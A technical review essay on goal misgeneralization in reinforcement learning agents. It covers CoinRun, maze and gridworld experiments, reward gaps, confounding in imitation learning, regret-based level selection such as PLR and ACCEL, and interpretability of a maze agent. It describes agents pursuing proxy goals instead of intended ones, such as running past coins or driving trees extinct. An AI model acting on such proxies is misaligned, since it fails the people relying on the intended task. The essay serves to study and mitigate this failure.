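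Collecting the coin ends a CoinRun episode, so an agent that misses it may spend longer on the level. Suppose an episode takes 50 steps when the coin is at the end and 200 when the agent runs past it. If 2% of levels have a misplaced coin, those levels account for 7.5% of the steps. However, the agent would spend most of the extra steps near the end wall, where there is no coin. Episode length cannot increase these levels' share of steps in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues if every new level gets 128 steps, as their settings imply.

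Shah and colleagues measured a much larger shift in the game Tree Gridworld. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The intended goal is to chop sustainably, and the proxy is to chop as fast as possible. The agent learns continually, without separate episodes. At first it moves at random and rarely chops a tree, so about ten trees are usually standing and any improvement at chopping increases its reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when trees are scarce, which hardly ever happens at this stage.

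As the agent improved, it made trees scarce. It cut down every tree in most copies of the game and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Only after that did it learn to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop readily when there were more. Pursuing the proxy had given the agent the experience that corrected its behavior, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't change its training set. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and recovery was impossible.

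The agent's behaviour can also hide the evidence. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent follows certain paths so regularly that it learns correlations that hold only along those paths. For example, an agent that always collects a key in its first 20 steps could learn to head for the door at step 21 without checking whether it has the key. If something delayed it, it would reach the locked door without the key. The game has not changed, and the correlation exists only because of how the agent plays. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several earlier studies that report this problem and separates it from generalization to environments with new rewards, observations or dynamics.

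The effective share can therefore rise or fall during training. As an agent becomes more competent, it may reach distinguishing situations more often, as with the trees, or settle into a routine that avoids them. A plot of return against the share of distinguishing levels at the start of training does not show either change.

### The reward gap

A classifier that follows the spurious feature gets a minority example wrong, whereas an agent that follows a proxy may lose anywhere from almost none to all of the reward on a distinguishing level. The reward gap, Δ, is the proxy-following policy's regret on that level. Averaged over training, this regret is α × Δ, where α is the share of distinguishing levels, so halving Δ weakens the incentive to drop the proxy as much as halving α. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1, the condition α ≤ ε therefore becomes α × Δ ≤ ε, which is easier to satisfy.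 Whenever it holds, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere is near-optimal.

Discounting determines the size of the gap when the agent can pursue the proxy first and the goal afterwards. In the two cheese games, reaching the cheese after d steps gives a return of γ^(d−1), with γ = 0.999. The distances in the table are invented. The cheese is 10 steps away by the direct route and 35 by way of the corner. In the last row, the agent could open three chests after 10, 20 and 30 steps, but spends 40 extra steps collecting keys first. Returns in that row are divided by three so that the maximum is 1.

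| Behaviour on a distinguishing level | Best return | Return with proxy | Reward gap Δ | Share α at which the average loss reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner and stays there | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 | 1% |
| Goes to the corner, then to the cheese | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.024 | 41% |
| Goes to the dish, which ends the episode | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 | 1% |
| Collects surplus keys, then opens the chests | 0.981 | 0.943 | 0.038 | 26% |

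If the gap is small, distinguishing levels would have to be common before the proxy lowered the return by as much as 1%. The measured thresholds partly fit this. Distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of levels in keys and chests, where the proxy mainly causes delay, and about 1% in the dish game, where it ends the episode. The gap in keys and chests could be larger than the value in the table if the agent ran out of time before opening every chest.

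The corner game fits less well. It also needed about 10% distinguishing levels, but agents trained with a lower percentage earned little reward on those levels, so they cannot usually have gone on from the corner to the cheese. Their reward gap must have been close to that in the dish game. They also had many steps left after reaching the corner, which should have made finding the cheese by accident more likely.

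Overlap between the two goals may help explain this. An agent that goes to the corner first and then finds the cheese gets almost the full reward, and the update can reinforce the trip to the corner along with the later steps. The success therefore provides very little evidence against the corner as the goal, even though it supports the cheese. Nobody has tested this explanation. Alternatively, a fixed corner may be easier for the network to learn than a moving piece of cheese.

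Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows that an agent can keep pursuing a proxy goal even when its training includes evidence against that goal. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Collecting a shield earns nothing, but the shield destroys the next monster that collides with the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes and was then tested on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

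The short episodes contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agent was rewarded for eating some apples but never for picking up a shield. But monsters were present for almost all of the 25 steps, so always preferring shields reduced its reward only slightly. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered more situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The 25-step agent's preference for shields fell between the intended one and a constant one, so the evidence had some effect. The experiment varied only the length of the episodes, so it does not show how much of the change came from more frequent monster-free states and how much from the greater loss of reward per episode from following the proxy.

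### Fresh levels

The memorization account of spurious correlations assumes that a network trains on the same minority examples many times. In 50 passes over Waterbirds, for example, an image classifier trains on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land 50 times. An agent trained on newly generated levels has little chance to memorize exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels for every round of training and made five passes over the experience from each round before starting the next.

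If this argument is right, agents should need a smaller share of exceptions than classifiers, because they cannot memorize exceptions one by one. But in the corner game, agents trained on fresh levels still pursued the proxy when exceptions made up as much as about 1% of training. A learner can therefore keep relying on a proxy without memorizing the counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar reached the same conclusion for classifiers by training on fresh examples at every step.

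CoinRun is a partial contrast. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which is 2,000 steps per level, or about 20 visits if an episode lasts 100 steps. With random coins in 2% of levels, an agent could in principle have memorized where the coin was in those 2,000 levels. But it found coins far more often in the test levels too, so it must have learned something more general. If memorization were the main obstacle, training on a fixed set should have worked worse than training on fresh levels. Yet 2% helped greatly in CoinRun, while 1% was too little in the corner game. The games differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

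Shah and colleagues trained agents on almost 100 million CoinRun levels, and the agents still ran to the end of the level when the coin had always been there in training. This result can't show whether agents memorize exceptions, because the training levels contained none. When the coin was placed at random in the last 20% of each training level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. A direct test would keep α the same and train agents on fixed sets of levels of different sizes and on fresh levels. No published experiment seems to have done this.

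Training on too few levels can also cause a different failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that when training levels lack variety, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes. Such an agent fails because it can no longer play, not because it learned the wrong goal.

### Different proxies in the policy and the value estimate

A classifier has one set of outputs, so one test shows which feature it relies on. In the CoinRun agents, the policy and the critic are separate outputs of a network with shared image-processing layers, and they learned different proxies. The policy learned "move right" and the critic learned "reach the wall".

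Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic also responded to the coin by comparing its predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the predictions were much higher at the end of the level. Maps of which pixels affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to favour different solutions when more than one fits the data.

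A mistaken critic can weaken the evidence from a distinguishing level. The algorithm in these experiments does not compare each action only with the final return. It adds up the surprises that follow, giving less weight to later ones:

surprise = reward + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

advantage = surprise now + (γλ) × next surprise + (γλ)² × the one after + …

Both papers set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so the weight of a prediction error in judging an earlier decision shrinks by a factor of γλ ≈ 0.949 per step. Suppose an agent runs past a coin 50 steps before the end wall. The critic's predictions rise as the agent approaches the wall, which counts in favour of continuing. The negative prediction error comes only when the agent reaches the wall and gets no reward, and its weight in judging the decision to pass the coin is 0.949⁵⁰, or about 7%. Most of the correction has to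 come from improved predictions earlier in the level.

This calculation suggests that agents with a misled critic need more distinguishing levels, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure how the critic changed with the share of levels that had randomly placed coins. They also note that the policy could pursue a proxy even if the critic were accurate. Measuring the critic and the policy separately at each share would show whether one begins to reflect the intended goal at a lower share than the other.

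### Wrong goal or lost ability

Worst-group accuracy does not show whether a model relies on the wrong feature or has lost the ability to do the task. A low return in reinforcement learning is ambiguous in the same way. For Waterbirds, testing the model on birds without backgrounds ruled out lost ability.

Agents need similar checks. One is to score their behaviour by the proxy, as in the grid worlds. Another is to compare the agent with one that acts at random. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that chose a bad order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, which an agent that was merely lost would not do. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability.

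Langosco and colleagues ran a more formal test on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote four kinds of path by hand and used likelihoods to score two explanations for each, with a lower score meaning a better explanation. The explanations were that the path came from a policy heading for some square, or from fixed reactions to whatever was directly ahead.

| Path | Score as goal-seeking | Score as fixed reactions | Probability of goal-seeking |
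|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test correctly identified the wandering path as the only one without a goal. But the researchers had designed the paths to illustrate these cases, and they say the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The test also doesn't show whether the agent could have reached the intended goal. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that it could to their definition, and count a model as capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt makes it perform well.

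Without such checks, the measured curve may overstate the share of distinguishing levels the agent needs to learn the goal. If distinguishing levels are also harder to play, some failures at low α will come from lack of practice, and adding distinguishing levels will raise the return by giving the agent more practice.

### Imitation learning and pretrained agents

Some of these differences shrink when an agent learns from demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed, which is ordinary supervised learning. Every recorded situation comes with the right action, so the agent does not have to find it by accident, and its own behaviour does not alter the training data.

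The supervised problem then returns in full. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a standard example, in which an imitator learning to drive sees the dashboard brake light and learns to brake when it is already on. Suppose the expert brakes for 20 frames out of every 200. The rule fails only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so the minority fraction is 1%. Although the rule is right on 99% of frames, a car that followed it on the road would never start to brake.

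*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as low supervised loss combined with poor performance once the agent acts for itself. The agent thus controls what it encounters during use rather than during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports the problem in several control tasks and in realistic driving. Giving the imitator more information could worsen the problem, as the brake light does. The paper's remedy lets the agent interact with the environment or query the expert to find out which inputs matter, which brings back some of the trial and error that cloning avoids.

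Labels cannot help if the demonstrations contain no exceptions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that grasps a cup correctly in every training case by using its position relative to a bowl, and may fail when the bowl is elsewhere. Learning a reward from human comparisons of trajectory pairs has a similar weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

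Pretraining could also narrow the gap between agents and classifiers, because an agent that already knows how to carry out many tasks may try the intended behaviour more often. In the example with 100 distinguishing episodes, raising the success rate from a tenth to a half would give 50 episodes of positive evidence instead of ten. The higher success rate would also make loss of ability a less likely explanation for failure. But a pretrained agent might equally begin with a firm preference for the proxy and almost never try anything else. No measured curve supports either possibility.

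Pretraining does not remove the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6 + 2", it asked for the value of 6, although the instructions were to answer once all the values were known. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, exploration or critic, but none of the ten examples distinguished "ask for what is missing" from "always ask something first".

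## Reweighting levels and reusing learned features in reinforcement learning

Both supervised remedies have plausible counterparts for agents. A training program can more often pick the levels on which an agent does badly, much as group reweighting gives more weight to waterbirds on land. It can also replace only the last layer of a trained agent's network. Researchers have tested the first idea in small games, but the evidence on the second is indirect.

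### Training against the largest regret

Instead of maximizing the average return, minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret on its worst level is as small as possible:

minimax regret policy = the policy π that minimizes (max over levels θ of regret of π on θ)

In their Theorem 2, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to this ideal cannot pursue the proxy goal at much cost to the intended one. Suppose training finds a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value. The proof then takes three steps:

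1. The agent observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a largest regret of zero.
2. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level.
3. Its average regret over any mixture of levels cannot exceed its largest regret, so that is also at most ε.

The result does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the earlier example with an ε of 2%, a policy with a near-optimal average could fall more than 0.5 short of the best return in testing, whereas one within 2% of minimax regret falls at most 0.02 short. But the same tolerance is much harder to meet here because it applies to the worst level instead of the average, and the theorem does not show that any training method can meet it. If the method for finding bad levels misses the largest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

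The first step fails if the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. Every policy has a regret of at least about 0.5 on one of them. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 on all the other levels is still a minimax regret policy, so the objective does not reward doing better there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to their bound and point to a refinement of the objective that could remove it.

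### Level replay and level editing

No program can search every possible level for the largest regret, so practical methods keep a buffer of levels on which the agent has recently done badly. One of them is robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it works as follows:

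1. In about two rounds out of three, generate 256 new levels from the ordinary mixture and run the current policy on them without updating it.
2. Estimate the policy's regret on each new level, and keep the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
3. In the remaining rounds, draw levels from the buffer, train the policy on them and update their regret estimates.

Sampling favours levels with high estimated regret but also gives some weight to levels with old estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that this limits the errors that build up as the policy changes.

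Jiang and colleagues argue for running the policy on new levels without learning from them, because training on random levels pulls the policy towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of training uses replayed levels, the largest regret at equilibrium is at most 2(1 − p) above its minimum. When p is one third, that limit is 1.33, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. Training only on replayed levels brings the limit to zero, although real training may never reach the equilibrium.

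*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a step after each training round. It makes small random changes to the levels just used, runs the policy on the edited copies, and keeps those with high estimated regret. This relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 changes per copy, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In their main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

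ACCEL can still multiply the distinguishing levels it has, whereas under PLR⊥ the generator has to produce each one separately. If ACCEL copied every distinguishing level in the buffer once per round, up to 256 copies at a time, and every copy displaced an ordinary level, copies of a single distinguishing level could fill the buffer in about 23 rounds. Training in the two cheese games lasted about 6,100 rounds.

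Increasing the share of distinguishing levels in the buffer lowers the ε/α limit on average regret in those levels. If ε is 0.02, the limit falls to 0.04 when they make up half of training.

### Results in the grid worlds

In the corner game, 1% distinguishing levels were too few when training on the fixed mixture. At the same share, every regret-based method produced agents that generally went to the cheese, and some of these methods also worked at lower shares. The most robust combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze. It worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

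At 0.001%, the generator would produce only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole ACCEL run on either cheese game. Agents given ordinary training saw about as many and learned the proxy. ACCEL's effect is much larger than that of reweighting on Waterbirds, where a large network could also memorize the 56 waterbirds on land. ACCEL's copies have new walls and starting points, so they add some variety as well as weight. But the edits never moved the cheese, so in the corner game the agents had trained on at most about 16 cheese positions away from the corner and must have generalized to many of the others. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested single agents on 122 positions, those trained with more advanced methods did well at more of them, though some methods left blind spots.

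The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long as ordinary training because the policy also had to play levels it did not learn from. The extra computing time does not explain the whole advantage. In the dish game, ordinary training at the lowest shares did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Making the dish more conspicuous also did less harm with the regret-based methods than with ordinary training. With extra grids showing the dish, these methods performed about as well as before and selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate. Level selection can apparently supply the larger share of distinguishing levels needed when a proxy is conspicuous, without anyone having to work out that share in advance.

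### When the estimate misses the levels that matter

Exact regret is available in these games because they are small. In the cheese games, the best return follows directly from the length of the shortest path. In keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Most environments allow no such calculation, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate that uses only the agent's own results:

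estimated regret = highest return so far on this level − average return of the current policy

In a deterministic maze, the agent cannot beat the best possible return, so this estimate can be too low but not too high. The estimate is least accurate where the agent has never done well. The returns below are invented. The maximum in keys and chests is close to 3 because each chest is worth 1.

| Level | Best possible | Highest so far | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
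|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese away from the corner, never found | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese away from the corner, found by accident | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| No path to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten keys and three chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Three keys and ten chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the estimate cannot distinguish a wrong goal from an impossible maze, but in the second, an accidental success is enough to reveal the problem. The last two rows show that the ranking can reverse, since exact regret would favour the level with scarce chests while the estimate favours the ordinary one.

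Something like this probably happened in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on the fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that distinguishing levels in this game contain far fewer chests than ordinary levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return on them by chance. This was the only game in which selecting levels by estimated regret failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL also did worse than PLR⊥ with the same estimate, perhaps because it creates more levels by editing those with high estimated regret, including the wrong ones.

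The problem is not specific to these games. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, took 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, and compared two common regret estimates with how the agent did on each level. One estimate rose slightly with success rate, and the other varied so much that it often gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. They propose choosing levels by learnability instead:

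learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on a level. An agent that reaches the true goal by accident in a tenth of its attempts gives a distinguishing level a learnability of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary level it solves 99% of the time. Learnability would therefore favour the distinguishing level, but it is also zero if the agent never succeeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied it as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

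Both estimates that Rutherford and colleagues examined use the critic's predictions, which could be a further weakness when the critic has learned a proxy. Suppose a CoinRun critic predicts a return of 9 because the end wall is ahead, but the agent runs past the coin and earns nothing. Maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return so far, gives −9 if the agent has never found that coin. Positive value loss averages only the cases where the outcome is better than predicted, so it gives about zero. The formulas therefore imply that the level the agent could learn the most from would rank near the bottom, though this is not a measured result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the problem by using actual returns for both terms of the subtraction.

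Researchers are still working on better signals. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) derives a lower bound on regret from the critic's values, but assumes those values are accurate. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, partly to avoid errors in the critic. It seems to be an open question whether either method would find levels that separate a goal from its proxy.

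### Regret compared with group loss

Regret-based training and group DRO both concentrate on the worst case, but they differ in what they measure.

| | Group DRO | Regret-based level selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to | The group with the highest training loss | The levels with the highest estimated regret |
| Must know | The group of every training example | The best achievable return on each level, or an estimate of it |
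| If the critical case never appears in training | Cannot add it | Cannot add it, unless edits create it |

Regret-based methods score each level separately, so they need no group labels, which makes them closer to Just Train Twice. But exact regret would be more selective than a first network's mistakes, because an ordinary level that the agent already plays perfectly has zero regret.

Comparing return with the best achievable return matters when some cases are impossible. Group DRO works if a good classifier can get a low loss in every group. If one group consisted of photographs too blurred to classify, its loss would stay high and group DRO would give it more and more weight. Similarly, in the corner game, the agents trained on the levels with the lowest return saw mostly unsolvable mazes. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible return but no regret, so regret-based methods quickly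 discard it.

PLR⊥ and ACCEL also have some protection against memorization, which weakens group DRO in large networks. Both measure regret on new levels before the agent has trained on them. If the agent has only memorized the levels in the buffer, new distinguishing levels will still have high regret, and they can replace the memorized levels if the regret estimate detects this.

### Levels that never appear

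When α is zero, the generator produces no distinguishing levels, so neither PLR⊥ nor the main version of ACCEL has any to amplify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested versions of ACCEL with other edits. In one, the last of the 12 changes could move the cheese to a random place or, in keys and chests, change which of the two objects was scarce. Even at α = 0, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels, with either exact or estimated regret, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization.

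Another version could also create distinguishing levels, but only as often as they occurred in the original mixture. It did worse than the main version because edited copies of distinguishing levels were usually ordinary. Preserving the rare levels was more useful than having a small chance of creating new ones.

These edits resemble the rewritten sentences in text classification, but the game automatically calculates the correct reward for each new level. A person still has to decide what an edit may change. A designer who suspects that the agent is heading for the corner would let edits move the cheese, but one who has not thought of that proxy might not. Regret can then be used to identify bad levels only among those that the generator and the edits can produce, and Theorem 2 covers only those levels.

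But the exceptions need not cover the whole range of test cases. In another experiment on the corner game, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Ordinary training failed for every region size. The regret-based methods raised the share of these restricted levels and in some cases led agents to find cheese elsewhere in the maze.

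### The cheese in the middle of the network

Retraining the last layer works only if the network already computes what the intended goal needs. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about this from one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During the agent's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. In test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after controlling for path length.

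About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used them, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. At the point where the paths diverged, this changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though this did not work for some locations. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network probably track its position too.

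This agent therefore represented the intended target even in mazes where it went to the corner. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise birds that they misclassified because of the background. An easy repair might be to strengthen the signal for the cheese or weaken the one for the corner. Mini and colleagues tried both, using the difference in the network's activity with and without the cheese, and a similar difference for the corner.

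| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese signal | Goes to the cheese much less |
| Add the cheese signal again | No clear effect |
| Add the corner signal | Goes to the corner more |
| Subtract the corner signal | No clear reduction in going to the corner |

Of the four changes to the agent, only the two that should have made it worse had the expected effect. Doubling the cheese signal should have helped if goals combined as additively as bird and background do in the Waterbirds logits. However, the edits were made in the middle of the network, and retraining a layer can produce combinations that adding a fixed signal cannot.

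The agent's training also required it to locate the cheese within the five-by-five region, so this agent is a weak test of whether agents represent a goal that training never required. Similarly, CelebA without blond men still required networks to recognise blond hair on women. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent with the cheese always in the corner square, and that agent would be a better test. In CoinRun, where the coin had also always been in one place during training, the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's predictions.

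### A test of the last layer

A limited search found no study that retrained, reset or fine-tuned only the final layers of an agent that pursued a proxy. Brown and Young did not compare layers, so their two-stage experiments do not show where in the network the values from the first stage persisted.

Last-layer retraining may be less effective for agents than for classifiers. A classifier's last layer can label a bird if the features describe the bird, but an agent's last layer has to select a move, and the right move depends on the route through the maze as well as the position of the cheese. If the later layers compute only the route to the corner, the last layer receives no information about the route to the cheese, even if the middle layers clearly represent the cheese's position.

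The corner game would allow a direct test. One could train agents at several values of α, including zero, then freeze all of the policy except the last layer and replace that layer with one fitted on a small set of new mazes, half with the cheese in the corner and half with it elsewhere. The label for each position of the mouse would be the first step of a shortest path to the cheese, with any tied step counted as correct. With labels, the agent doesn't have to find the cheese by accident. Repeating the experiment with rewards instead of labels would show how much that matters.

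The main measure should be return on distinguishing levels, because small errors add up over a path. An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 36% of attempts, although it can often recover from a wrong step. The mazes should also include positions that the original agent rarely visited, since the retrained agent will take different routes.

Controls are essential because the cheese is plainly marked in the agent's input, and even an untrained network passes on some of that information. The same new layer should also be fitted to a network with random weights and to one trained to reach the corner in mazes without cheese. The second control corresponds to the Dominoes network trained only on the top digits. An agent trained entirely on distinguishing levels would show the highest score to expect.

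| Result for an agent trained at α = 0 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| A new last layer works well, and both controls fail | The agent already computed routes to the cheese |
| Only retraining from the middle of the network onwards works, and both controls fail | The agent represented the cheese but not the route to it |
| The network with random weights does equally well | The maze is too simple to test what the agent learned |
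| The network trained without cheese does equally well | General route-finding is enough, and the agent need not have represented the goal |

Varying the number of retraining mazes would also give a dose-response curve for the last layer alone. If a few dozen distinguishing mazes were enough, saving rare levels for retraining might work better than mixing them into the original training, as it did for minority images on CelebA.
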